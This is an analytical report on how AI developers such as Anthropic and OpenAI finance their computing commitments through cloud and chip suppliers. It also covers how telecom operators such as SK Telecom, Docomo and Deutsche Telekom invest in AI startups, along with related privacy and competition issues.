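Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft commit it to spending at least $276.2 billion in total. If it uses less than it promised, it owes a shortfall payment. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company wrote in the draft that Reuters saw, and the Amazon contract has similar terms. A developer that promised to spend $110 billion and needed only $90 billion would pay the other $20 billion and receive nothing for it. Anthropic pays only as the cloud providers deliver capacity, not in advance, as Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

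Under these terms, the cost of computing no longer falls when business is bad. The terms also let other companies borrow to build data centers. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The data centers are on other companies' balance sheets, and those companies can finance them because Anthropic has promised to pay.

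Some of the $900.9 billion is less firm than the rest. In the November 2 version, $213.8 billion depended on termination rights or on conditions such as financing, sites and regulatory approval. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts fewer contracts and reports $441.7 billion that Anthropic cannot cancel and $218 billion that it can partly cancel. The four suppliers with the firmest claims, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom, are all shareholders. This may be due more to their size than to their ownership stakes, since few other companies could promise that much capacity.

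Anthropic can still choose which machines do which work. It runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD, and it built its own software layer to spread work among them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. It has also started leasing equipment directly and paying outside partners for the buildings and power. This gives it some bargaining power over new orders but doesn't help much with existing ones, because moving work from Amazon to Google leaves the Amazon minimum in place, and Anthropic describes such moves as "costly, time-consuming".

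### What OpenAI has promised to buy

OpenAI has promised its suppliers more than $730 billion. *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), a German stock-market analysis dated December 4, puts Oracle at about $300 billion, Microsoft at $250 billion, Amazon at $138 billion, the cloud company CoreWeave at $22 billion and the chip designer Cerebras at $20 billion. Many of these amounts are maximums, and Oracle's five-year contract starts in 2027. *Hyperscaler-Aktien nach dem OpenAI-Schock* gives a total of about $750 billion due by the end of the decade, though Oracle's contract must run past 2030.

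Most of OpenAI's contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, as AIStockWire notes, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $730 billion it would owe if it stopped growing. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors it was aiming for about $600 billion of computing spending by 2030, down from an earlier $1.4 trillion, according to Futurism.

OpenAI's computing commitments total more than 14 times its annualized revenue of about $50 billion. Anthropic's total about 13 times its annualized revenue, calculated as third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. But Anthropic's payments run to 2045, and it owes less than seven times its annualized revenue before the end of 2030. OpenAI owes much more relative to revenue in the near term, unless a good part of the maximum amounts in its contracts never comes due.

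### Money that arrives at milestones

Amazon has promised Anthropic $15 billion, which it releases in installments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches specified levels of computing capacity. This is probably what remains of the $20 billion Amazon offered in April 2026, because one $5 billion installment since then would explain why its total investment has risen from $13 billion to $18 billion. However, NDTV Profit lists the $20 billion and the $15 billion separately.

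When Amazon ties its investment to a capacity milestone, Anthropic receives the cash just as its computing bill grows. This is much like a loan for buying the lender's product, except that Amazon receives a claim on Anthropic's value instead of a fixed repayment. It also gives Anthropic a reason to expand its computing on schedule even when demand is weak.

The suppliers' investments cover well under half of each computing contract, and the rest has to come from other sources. If Amazon paid every installment, it would have invested $33 billion in Anthropic, or 30% of Anthropic's minimum commitment of $110 billion to Amazon. Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and promised another $20 billion, which together equal 35% of Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google. Amazon has promised OpenAI $50 billion, or 36% of what OpenAI may spend with it. These percentages are upper limits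 because some of the money paid for earlier computing.

Broadcom's arrangement is the most openly circular, because the chip supplier could lend its customer the money for the rent. Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom to cover quarterly lease payments, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. The notes carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may turn the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. Anthropic would then owe more interest, and could have to give up more of the company, when its revenue was already falling short.

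### Selling through the investors' clouds

Anthropic also depends on its cloud providers to sell Claude. In the first half of 2026, 48% of its revenue, about $7.8 billion, came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023.

The fees are large and seem to be rising. In 2025 the cloud providers kept about 16 cents of every dollar, according to a calculation in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). In the first half of 2026, the fees Anthropic paid to all its sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If the whole increase went to the three clouds, they kept roughly 35 cents of every dollar. Other partners received some of it, so the real rate is lower, but they would need to have received a large share to bring the rate back down to 16 cents.

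The three clouds can see Anthropic's prices and contract terms, and Anthropic warned investors that the clouds might favor their own models. Amazon is also a major sales channel for Anthropic, so a dispute over server prices could affect sales. Smaller customers who buy through Amazon may have no direct contract with Anthropic, and some would probably pick another model from Amazon's catalog.

### Chip makers as investors

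Nvidia's investments often return to it less directly than Amazon's. Nvidia has committed to invest $20 billion in Anthropic, half of it in November 2025 and half alongside the November 2026 listing, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia’s Massive Investment Portfolio Is Really a Bet on 4 Companies* (2026). Anthropic rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda, and Nvidia owns shares in all three. Its SpaceX stake, worth almost $19.7 billion at the end of September, is its largest disclosed holding. Anthropic can therefore use Nvidia's money to pay SpaceX, which can then spend it on Nvidia's chips.

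Nvidia's stakes in private companies were worth $65.5 billion in the latest quarter, up from $22 billion in January 2026, according to UA.News' *Value of Nvidia’s stakes in private companies rises to $65.5 billion*. Nvidia spent $58 billion on shares in the first nine months of its fiscal year, compared with $5 billion in the same period a year earlier. It can afford this because it generated $43.8 billion of free cash flow in a single quarter. The Information describes its investments in customers as a way to fend off competition and lock in growth.

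Nvidia also guarantees other companies' debts, which costs it nothing unless they fail to pay. Of its $118 billion in guarantees, $105 billion backs a $500 billion data center project for OpenAI in Ohio. *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia's planned backstop for OpenAI fell from $250 billion to under $120 billion in August 2026.

Nvidia has since sounded more cautious. finanzen.at's *Nvidia's Biggest Stock Holding Isn't a Chipmaker* (2026) quotes Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, as saying in November that the company was "rigorously evaluating future investments, commitments, and guarantees". Jensen Huang, who started many of these investments, has returned as chief executive, so the caution may not last.

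AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics processors, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply Anthropic with computing worth more than $20 billion. In a 2025 deal with OpenAI, also a customer, AMD instead gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 10% of AMD for one cent a share. The Decoder reports that AMD's share price rose nearly 24% on the day of that deal. OpenAI could therefore profit from the effect of its own order on its supplier's share price.

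### Does outside money pay the bills?

Critics say these deals make demand look larger than it is, because a supplier invests in its customer, counts the customer's orders as sales and builds more data centers based on those orders. Defenders reply that developers buy computing because people pay to use their models. Anthropic has fit both descriptions at different times.

According to Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion*, Amazon and Google agreed in 2023 to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which then spent much of it on their clouds. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing and had $4.6 billion of revenue. Investors made up the difference, which fits the critics' description of circular financing.

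By 2026, revenue from customers was covering Anthropic's computing costs, with $33.2 billion in revenue for the first nine months against roughly $18.8 billion of compute and infrastructure costs. thezvi highlights that, as of June 30, the company had raised $141.1 billion over its lifetime and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Anthropic would not hold this much if it had simply returned Amazon's and Google's recent billions to them as payments for servers.

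The defenders' reply has two problems, even for Anthropic. First, Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also its customers, and press accounts of the prospectus don't show how much Claude they buy for their own use, so an unknown part of the "outside" revenue comes from investors. Second, only $2.4 billion of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic used most of the rest to train and research new models. Its customers pay for this spending without having ordered it, and Anthropic is betting that they will want the next model too.

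Still, the capacity has not been idle. When demand exceeded the capacity it had under contract, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing at prices well above its long-term rates. A November survey by the research firm Futurum, which Patience cites, found that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked work at 62% of companies using Claude in the previous 30 days.

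Future payments are the bigger uncertainty. The $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030 averages about $106 billion a year. Compute and infrastructure took 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second. To keep the payments at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $183 billion of revenue a year, about 2.7 times its third-quarter pace. It has grown faster than that before, but its quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million back to a loss of $567 million. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company plans its capacity around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts.

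Anthropic will not run short of cash soon. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The listing raised $91.6 billion before fees, and seven suppliers invested $26 billion in the private sale (Anthropic, 2026). Those two sums total about three and a half times what it owes over the following year. Suppliers provided only 22% of the new money.

OpenAI currently looks worse than Anthropic on the same test, so the critics' charge is stronger against it, though the evidence is thinner because OpenAI publishes no cash flow statement. In 2025 it had $13.1 billion of revenue and burned $8 billion in cash. Its annualized revenue in late 2026 was almost 20% below its internal plan and had stopped growing. Amazon and Nvidia, which both profit from OpenAI's computing needs, promised $80 billion of its $122 billion funding round in March 2026.

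### Who loses if growth stops

Supplier guarantees shift some losses from lenders to suppliers but don't eliminate them. In October 2026 Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed on a $63 billion deal to finance a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers any shortfall between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding debt. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion to bring the lenders up to $29 billion, and the lenders would lose the other $11 billion. Broadcom's maximum exposure is about $43 billion.

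Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA noted that Google's specialized chips, which Broadcom produces, are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, said that such guarantees from suppliers may lower the risk for each lender while concentrating it in the financial system as a whole. If a customer failed, its supplier would lose that customer's business, pay out on the guarantee and see its shares in the customer fall, all at the same time.

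Shares of companies that supply OpenAI with computing fell on December 4, 2026, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. Microsoft's fell 3.7%, Oracle's 9.4%, CoreWeave's 12.2% and Cerebras's 17.7%. Cerebras has a contract with OpenAI worth almost 40 times its 2025 revenue, and OpenAI had lent it $1 billion and holds rights to buy its shares. OpenAI could account for about 45% of Oracle's $664 billion order backlog, and Oracle's credit rating is one notch above junk. Oracle had announced two weeks earlier that its OpenAI contract was fully funded, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. That funding lets Oracle build the data centers, but the company still depends on OpenAI to pay for using them.

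## How telecom operators invest in AI startups and build products with them

Telecom operators put far less money into AI startups than cloud providers and chip makers do, and little of that money returns to them as payments for computing. An operator usually wants a product it can run in its own network or call centers and later sell to its customers. It generally invests through a venture arm, and the arm's hardest work comes after it buys the shares.

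### One deal from first meeting to resale

NTT Docomo, Japan's largest mobile operator, owns a venture arm, NTT DOCOMO Ventures, that invests for the whole NTT group. NTT DOCOMO Ventures' *Case Studies* includes a deal with Alation, a US company whose software helps employees find and understand their company's data. The venture arm helped bring Alation into Docomo's data analytics platform, starting with a proof of concept, a short, limited trial to test whether the product worked for Docomo. The trial showed clear cost savings, and Docomo adopted the product in full. NTT Data, the group's IT services company, then agreed to resell it as part of its global range.

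The published account is only a few lines long and leaves out the dates, the savings, the size of any stake and the names of the people who approved each step. Large companies commonly divide the decisions like this:

| Step | Who usually decides | Why a deal may stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Scouting | The venture arm's staff | No business unit wants the product |
| Small stake | The fund's manager or an investment committee | The price is too high |
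| Proof of concept | The head of the unit that would use the product | The unit has no spare staff for a trial |
| Access to data or the network | Privacy, security and network staff | They carry the risk and other people get the benefit |
| Supply contract | The business unit and the purchasing department | The savings don't justify replacing a working system |
| Resale | A sales unit or sister company | Customers already buy something similar |

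Docomo's venture arm, NTT DOCOMO Ventures, scouts from offices in Tokyo and Silicon Valley for startups in fields where an NTT company could work with them, according to its *Investment Policy*. A promising startup with no likely partner inside the group therefore probably gets no offer. The arm is also the general partner of Docomo's newest fund, which means it runs the fund and makes the investments. Docomo wholly owns the arm, so it can set the policy without approving each investment. KDDI, a rival Japanese operator, has an independent venture capital firm, Global Brain, run its funds. An outside firm probably knows the startup market better, but may find it harder to persuade a call center manager to lend staff for a trial.

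Deals are most likely to stall between the trial and the supply contract. An innovation budget often covers the low cost of a trial, but a contract commits a business unit to paying every year, connecting the product to old systems, and relying on a supplier that might not exist in five years. PwC Korea's *AI 시대, 통신사는 어떻게경쟁우위를 확보할것인가* argues that operators' long-term competitiveness depends on moving AI out of separate pilots and into a shared data system.

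NEDO, a Japanese public agency, wrote a guide to adopting AI that draws on a competition with 114 entries, some of them in customer support. NEDO recommends that before a trial, companies decide which tasks to give the AI and which to leave to people, prepare the data, and recruit testers from both the developers and the staff who do the job. Without this preparation, a company can run a technically successful trial and still not know whether the product would help in everyday work.

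An operator can also build a startup's technology into a product it sells. NTT East, a regional carrier in the same group, chose another startup's technology for a cloud service that uses AI to detect anomalies. This avoids the difficulty of staffing an internal trial, but the operator's customers then find the faults. Both published cases are successes, and a venture arm has little reason to publicize failures, so we can't tell from these cases how often a deal gets this far.

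### Four operators' funds

The four operators in the table below all say they invest to help their own businesses, but they back startups of different ages and invest very different amounts.

| Operator and fund | Size | Stage | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singtel (Singapore), AI Growth Fund, 2026 | $250 million | Growth | AI that group companies can deploy soon |
| NTT Docomo (Japan), Docomo Innovation Fund IV, January 2026 | 15 billion yen, about $96 million | All, mainly early and growth | New businesses for the 2030s |
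| KDDI (Japan), Open Innovation Fund V | Not announced; Fund III had 20 billion yen | Not announced | New businesses, especially in AI and "deep tech" |
| Deutsche Telekom (Germany), T.Capital Tech Fund | 2 billion euros | Mainly growth | Technology that fits group strategy |

Singtel's venture arm, Innov8, invests in companies that already have a working product. According to TelecomDrive's *Singtel Innov8 unveils new US$250 million global AI Growth Fund* (2026), after Innov8 invests, Singtel and its Australian operator Optus test the product in live networks, the group's data centers run it, and its IT services company, NCS, fits it into the systems of businesses and governments. The new fund doubles the money Innov8 manages to $500 million. Singtel reports an annual return of 26% on investments since 2021, so its strategic aims have not obviously cost it money.

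Docomo is more patient, with a fund that runs for ten years. NTT DOCOMO Ventures' *Establishment of DOCOMO Innovation Fund IV, a Corporate Venture Investment Fund* (2025) describes the goal as growth in the 2030s. Global Venturing puts Docomo's total commitment across four funds since 2013 at more than $350 million. NTT DOCOMO Ventures says it also manages a separate series of funds for the wider NTT group, including a 20 billion yen fund that started in 2023.

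KDDI has invested about 40 billion yen in 150 startups since 2012, according to TelecomDrive's *KDDI forms Open Innovation Fund V to Drive Future Growth*. This averages about 270 million yen per startup, or $1.7 million at the exchange rate Global Venturing used for Docomo. Investments of that size let KDDI learn about many companies but give it little influence over any except very young ones.

Deutsche Telekom's fund is by far the largest, but it is not limited to AI and might not be limited to minority stakes. Leigers's *Deutsche Telekom strengthens its commitment to the defense sector* describes its investment in Quantum Systems, a maker of surveillance drones. TelcoTitans' *DT picks in-house exec to lead new €2bn tech M&A fund* reports that the fund's manager would seek to acquire high-tech growth companies. Even if the whole fund went to one developer, it would not match a single $5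 billion installment of Amazon's investment in Anthropic.

In June 2026, the telecom operators NTT, SK Telecom of South Korea and Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan launched a joint fund, the IOWN AI Fund, according to Telecompaper's *SKT makes additional investment in Anthropic to support AI collaboration*. At the launch, SK Telecom disclosed that it had just invested more in Anthropic, which it had first backed three years earlier.

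### SK Telecom's stake in Anthropic

The Silicon Valley venture arm of SK Telecom, Korea's largest mobile operator, invested in Anthropic in 2023, when investors valued Anthropic at about $5 billion, according to SBS's *앤트로픽 상장으로 최태원 SK그룹 4조 4천억 원 '잭폿'*. That August, the parent company invested another $100 million and signed an agreement to develop a language model for telecom operators, according to SK Telecom's *SKT Invests USD 100 Million in Anthropic* (2023).

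Anthropic then sold new shares in repeated funding rounds, which diluted the stakes of investors that bought none. The Korean journalist 고 reported in March 2026 that SK Telecom's stake had fallen from about 0.7% in a filing the year before to 0.3%. SK Telecom valued the remaining stake at about 1.38 trillion won, more than ten times the $100 million it had invested.

SK Telecom bought another 157,189 Anthropic shares in the first half of 2026, as part of Anthropic's $65 billion funding round. 정 reports that SK Telecom's chief executive, Jung Jai-hun, said the company got the chance because it had invested early. The shares cost 139.9 billion won, about half of SK Telecom's total investment in Anthropic, but increased its holding by only about 4%. So the financial case for the second purchase was much weaker than for the first, and Jung justified it by the companies' continuing cooperation.

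SK Telecom paid about $204 million for its stake in Anthropic, which came to about 38.6 million shares after a ten-for-one split in September. The stake was worth $3.2 billion at the offer price of $83 and about $3.75 billion at the first day's close on November 19, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's record IPO*. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 that day. The next day they closed at $88.91, according to The Korea Times' *After SpaceX's volatile debut, ETF managers take more cautious approach toward Anthropic* (2026), reducing the stake's value to about $3.43 billion. At early December's price of $110.76, it was worth about $4.28 billion.

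The number of shares could still change slightly. Some Korean reports put it at about 40 million because the early investment carries an anti-dilution clause, which can give its holder extra shares on conversion. SK Telecom has not confirmed that figure, according to *앤트로픽 상장 앞둔 SKT...지분 매각·AI 투자 재원에 달린 셈법* (전, 2026).

### What became of the joint model

In 2023, Anthropic and SK Telecom planned a multilingual version of Claude for telecom operators around the world, covering Korean, English, Japanese, Spanish and other languages. SK Telecom's experts would comment on Claude's answers to telecom questions, and Anthropic would use the comments to fine-tune the model, or train it further for this purpose, according to *SKT Partnership Announcement* (2023). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was to oversee the customization and the product plan. SK Telecom would thus supply expertise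 and a place to use the model, while Anthropic would do the training and set the direction.

Within days of the investment, SK Telecom announced a strategy of combining several companies' models with its own, according to Asia Business Daily's *SKT Advances Multi-LLM... Targeting Generative AI Market for Enterprise and Public Use*. By April 2024, its telecom model had become a family of models built on SK Telecom's own A.X, OpenAI's GPT and Claude (The Korea Times, 2024). Developers trained them on the vocabulary of phone plans, membership schemes and handset subsidies, and on the company's internal guidelines. The models were then trained further using people's ratings of their answers, according to Asia Business Daily's *SKT to Launch Telco LLM in June*.

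SK Telecom began a month-long trial in its customer center in October 2024. In March 2025, 19 months after signing the agreement, the company announced that a version of Claude was in use there, according to Asia Business Daily's *SKT Innovates Customer Support with Telco LLM Based on Generative AI 'Claude'*. The model searches documents and suggests answers to agents during calls, then writes a summary and a list of follow-up tasks.

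According to Anthropic's *Customer story*, agents rated the model's answers during calls 34% higher than before, and fine-tuning cut the share of poor answers by 68% compared with the same model without it. The 68% reduction is better evidence that the partnership's own work was worth doing. The 34% gain also depended on a document search system that SK Telecom built itself, so it can't be credited to Claude alone. On the paperwork after calls, the model reached about 89% of the quality of human agents' work.

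To go into service, the model had to be fast as well as accurate, because a customer service agent with a customer on the line can't wait long for a suggestion. Eric Davis, who led SK Telecom's AI partnerships, said the company put a lot of effort into speed and capacity on Bedrock, Amazon's catalog of AI models, through which it runs Claude. Although SK Telecom owns part of Anthropic, it uses the joint product through the cloud of Amazon, a much larger shareholder that normally takes a commission on such sales.

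Anthropic's account names no operator other than SK Telecom that uses the telecom model. The model was meant for the industry, but as far as either company has shown, it has become an assistant for one operator's call centers. SK Telecom meanwhile developed more models of its own. One of them, A.X 4.0, is based on Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Asia Business Daily's *SKT Open-Sources Korean-Language Specialized A.Dot LLM, "Available for Enterprise Use"*. The A.X models have written the summaries in a call service since May 2025, two months after the Claude announcement, according to SK Telecom's *A.X LLM Series*.

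SK Telecom also leads a group of companies in the Korean government's program to build national AI models. It unveiled a model with 519 billion parameters in December 2025 (SK Telecom, 2025) and one with 688 billion in July 2026 (Yun, 2026, *SKT, 6880억 변수 초거대 AI 'A.X K2' 공개*). On December 3, 2026, it announced a reorganization that puts its own models and the government's AI programs in a dedicated division (세계일보, *SKT, 통신·AI 양대 조직 통합… 사업총괄에 한명진 사장*). SK Telecom now develops models itself while holding a small stake in a much stronger developer.

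### Whether SK Telecom will sell

SK Telecom has not decided to sell its shares and probably can't before the middle of 2027. An analyst at Yuanta Securities expects the restriction on the shares to end in mid-May, according to 성 (2026), in *SKT, 앤트로픽 상장 후 차익 매물⋯8%대 '급락'*. The exact terms are confidential.

The Korea Times reported after the listing that SK Telecom was weighing a sale. A few days earlier, 전 had quoted an industry source as saying the company was not reviewing one. Both accounts draw on the company's November 4 earnings call. Chief financial officer Park Jong-seok said on the call that the decision would depend on possible business with Anthropic, market conditions, and how much money the company needed for growth, but he did not announce that a decision was under way.

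SK Telecom needs money because it wants to build very large AI data centers in Korea. Its subsidiary SK Hyper is discussing terms with three or four global companies, hopes to find enough customers for the first phase by mid-2027, and plans to start operating in the second half of 2029. SK Telecom intends to sign customers before seeking outside investors, but it must still pay for part of the construction.

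Anthropic may be one of those customers. In July 2026, at a ceremony with Korea's president, SK Telecom and Anthropic signed a preliminary agreement on a data center of around a gigawatt, the output of a large power plant. I found no confirmation that it had led to a contract with fixed amounts and dates. If Anthropic signed such a contract, SK Telecom would no longer need the shares to maintain the relationship, and selling some to pay for the data center would make sense. If it didn't, the shares would be SK Telecom's main remaining tie to Anthropic, and Jung said in June that he preferred cooperation to a quick profit. A partial sale in the second half of 2027 or later therefore looks more likely than either a full sale or none.

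### Stakes taken for national or regional control

Some operators invest so that their country or region will have its own AI developer. People in the industry call this goal sovereign AI, loosely meaning AI a country can run on infrastructure and models that no foreign company or government can switch off.

In November 2026, Deutsche Telekom (2026) announced that its T.Capital Tech Fund had invested 100 million euros in France's Mistral. The two companies plan to supply AI to German businesses and public bodies, particularly in industry and regulated sectors. Mistral will provide the models and business software, and Deutsche Telekom will provide data centers in Germany, existing customers, and staff to connect the models to those customers' systems. Deutsche Telekom described the investment as a first step toward a "future strategic partnership", so the investment came before the commercial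 contract.

Deutsche Telekom invested €100 million in Mistral, joining a round that had already raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, according to UA.News' *Deutsche Telekom invests €100 million in Mistral*. Its stake is therefore less than 0.5%. A shareholder that small cannot stop Mistral from being bought or from depending on foreign suppliers. Mistral had already agreed in the summer to run more of its computing with Microsoft in Europe and to put its models on Microsoft's platforms. If German customers gain more control, it will come mostly from where the models run. A bank that runs Mistral's models in Deutsche Telekom's Munich data center can keep its records there, and could do so even if Deutsche Telekom owned no shares.

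Bell Canada's investment arm made a similar commitment to Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses and governments. TelecomTV's *What's up with… Cohere, Jio Platforms, T-Mobile US* reports that Cohere was seeking 7 billion Canadian dollars (about $5 billion) at a valuation of 35.7 billion. The article gives no figure for Bell's investment. Bell and Cohere were already working together on Bell AI Fabric, the operator's AI infrastructure business, and in June 2026 they announced a large computing deal with two other suppliers in Canada.

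Cohere's round also shows how loosely investors use the word "sovereign". Germany's Schwarz Group is leading the round, Nvidia has also committed money, and Cohere is merging with the German developer Aleph Alpha. Schwarz wants to run the combined company's models in its own German cloud. Canada's government is investing directly, and it has powers over foreign takeovers and public purchasing that Bell lacks. Cohere offers Canadian and German customers independence from the largest American developers, which is less than national control.

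In Japan, the competing operators KDDI and NTT both invested in Sakana AI, which former Google researchers David Ha and Llion Jones founded in Tokyo in 2023. The startup announced funding from both in January 2024. KDDI (2024) invested through its third fund and promised to support the startup's research with data and other assets. NTT's venture arm became Sakana AI's largest Japanese shareholder after a first round of about 4.5 billion yen, according to NTT DOCOMO Ventures (2024). NTT had already begun joint research with the startup on linking many small AI models so that they use less power than one large model.

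KDDI's and NTT's contributions to Sakana AI complement each other, but the two operators compete for the same phone customers. KDDI has to be sure that nothing it shares with Sakana AI, which NTT partly owns, helps the startup build something for NTT. Contracts can keep the operators' data separate, but they can't easily separate what Sakana AI's researchers learn from working with both, which gives each operator a reason to withhold its most useful material.

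### A company that five operators own

Five telecom operators created their own AI developer instead of investing in an existing one. Deutsche Telekom, Singtel, SK Telecom, Japan's SoftBank and e& of the United Arab Emirates launched Syntelligence AI at the end of 2025, according to TelecomTV's *Five major telcos pump $37.5m into AI venture*. The UK-based company has $37.5 million in funding. Singtel told its investors that it holds 20%, and TelecomTV infers that each operator put in about $7.5 million.

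Syntelligence describes Security Shield as a product that uses network data to detect scam calls and block them before the phone rings, and Welcome Manager as a voice assistant that greets and helps an operator's customers. The company plans to train its products on billions of call patterns from its five owners. Prateek Choudhary, a former Facebook and Amazon executive, runs the company, and each owner has a board representative.

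Each of the five equal owners has much stronger rights in the joint venture than any of them has in a large developer. In an ordinary vote, any three could outvote the other two, although owners of a joint venture often agree that major decisions need everyone's consent. Shared control may slow the venture down. The alliance behind it existed by August 2023, when SK Telecom mentioned it in its Anthropic announcement, but the company launched more than two years later and has since published few details of its products.

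The sum is also tiny for AI. It might pay for a specialized scam detector, which can be a fairly small model, but could not pay for a competitor to Claude or GPT. Customers' phones are a sensible place to start, because an operator can see patterns across millions of calls that an app on one phone can't detect. For example, a caller that dials thousands of numbers in an hour and hangs up within seconds each time stands out in network records.

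### What operators bring, and the duties that follow

Operators have three things that cloud providers mostly lack.

Telecom operators' most distinctive asset is call data. An operator records which numbers called each other, when, for how long and through which mast, and it keeps recordings or transcripts of calls to its own customer service. A cloud provider may store these records for an operator, but only as a supplier, with no right to use them for itself.

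Operators also run networks under government license. A startup that wants to screen calls or manage traffic has to put its product inside such a network, where it can see how the product behaves under real load. Operators have many local customers, often including ministries, hospitals and small firms that would not buy directly from an American developer. SK Telecom's call centers serve speakers of different regional dialects, and Davis said Claude's natural manner in Korean was one reason for choosing it.

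Privacy law makes call data harder to use than most business data. The EU's ePrivacy Directive forbids operators to listen to or record customers' calls without consent, except where a law permits it. Operators must also delete or anonymize traffic data (the record of who called whom, when and for how long) once they no longer need it to carry the call or send the bill. They need the customer's consent to use it to sell services or offer extra ones. The directive lets operators use billing records to catch people who avoid paying for calls, but a scam detector that protects other customers doesn't clearly fall under that exception. Japan's telecom law also protects the secrecy of both call records and what callers say.

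The EU's General Data Protection Regulation adds duties that depend on how the startup uses the data. If the startup only runs a product for the operator, the operator remains responsible, and the contract must limit the startup to the operator's instructions. If the startup also uses the data to improve a product it sells to others, it becomes responsible too and needs its own legal basis. This matters for co-creation partnerships because startups often enter them to improve their general product.

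Training also makes it hard to honor deletion requests. An operator can erase a customer's records from its database, but a model trained on them may have memorized some details, and removing these reliably can mean retraining the model. Partners can avoid much of the problem by removing names and numbers before training, training on statistics of call patterns, or keeping each operator's data on its own systems and sharing only the trained result. SK Telecom's original plan with Anthropic needed fairly little customer data for training because it relied on experts' comments on answers. Using the model can still require customer data, since it can't summarize a customer's call without receiving the conversation.

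Combining customer data is hardest for Syntelligence, whose owners are in five countries with different laws. German law restricts sending customers' data abroad. The company has not explained how it combines the five owners' data or whether the raw records leave each country.

An operator must also protect its network. A startup with access to live systems gives attackers another way in, and the EU's network security rules, known as NIS2, require operators to manage risks from their suppliers. Korea's privacy regulator fined SK Telecom about 135 billion won in August 2025 after hackers stole SIM card data on some 23 million subscribers. The fine was almost as much as SK Telecom paid for its Anthropic shares in 2026. Fines of this size help explain why security staff may refuse a trial that the venture arm wants.

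### How much influence the stakes give

Telecom operators' shareholdings give them almost no influence over large model developers. SK Telecom owns 38.6 million shares of Anthropic, about 0.3% of the company, and even Amazon, which owns nearly 50 times as many, has no general voting rights. SK Telecom had no visible part in choosing Anthropic's directors and has no published right to approve the company's decisions. Deutsche Telekom's position in Mistral is similar.

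A stake can still bring small advantages. SK Telecom was able to invest in a later round that many investors wanted to join, and it has early access to a restricted Anthropic model through a security program. Its shares may have helped it get that access, but a large operator with a network to defend would have been a natural candidate anyway. Samsung's IT services company, Samsung SDS, partnered with Anthropic in July 2026 to roll out Claude to about 70,000 employees, and a customer that size probably gets at least as much of Anthropic's attention as a 0.3% shareholder.

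SK Telecom may depend more on Anthropic than Anthropic depends on it. In August 2026 the Yuanta analyst Lee Seung-woong calculated that SK Telecom's share price reflected 15 trillion won for its phone and broadband business and 4 trillion won for its Anthropic stake, according to 성 (2026), in *'초대어' 美 앤트로픽 IPO 임박⋯SKT 주가 92% '껑충'*. On that estimate, the stake made up about a fifth of SK Telecom's market value, although SK Telecom has no say in Anthropic. SK Telecom's shares fell more than 8% on the morning after Anthropic's listing, as investors who had bought them for exposure to Anthropic took their profits.

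Operators have more influence over small startups. A young company that sells to Docomo and NTT Data may get much of its revenue from the NTT group, and it will build the features the group asks for whether or not the group owns 2% of it. NTT was both Sakana AI's largest Japanese shareholder and its research partner, which gave it two ways to influence the company. At Syntelligence, the operators are owners, data suppliers and first customers, so they can decide what the company makes and what it does with the data. An operator's leverage over a startup comes mostly from its contracts with the startup and the customers it can bring, and it keeps that leverage if it sells its shares.

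## Effects on competition and the concentration of AI capability

A telecom operator that favors one startup does little harm to the rest, because they can approach dozens of other operators. Model developers have fewer suppliers of computing power to choose from. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the largest clouds, own shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or both, and train models that compete with those developers' models.

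The FTC's staff named three areas to watch in these partnerships: access to computing and talent, the cost of changing supplier, and the investor's access to sensitive information. They only briefly mentioned a fourth, that a company has less reason to beat a competitor it partly owns. They did not try to measure harm, which would have required evidence from companies other than the five they questioned.

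### Who gets scarce computing

A cloud provider supplies computing power to its own AI teams, the developers it has invested in, and other developers. The FTC's staff worried that a provider might limit how much those other developers can rent, because the provider shares in the profits of the developers it has backed.

Internal documents show a shortage of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models). In 2023 one provider wrote that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that wanted GPUs for short periods but could not sign long contracts. One provider also complained that a few large customers on steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of its GPUs, and that this encouraged hoarding. Late that year some developers waited months for servers.

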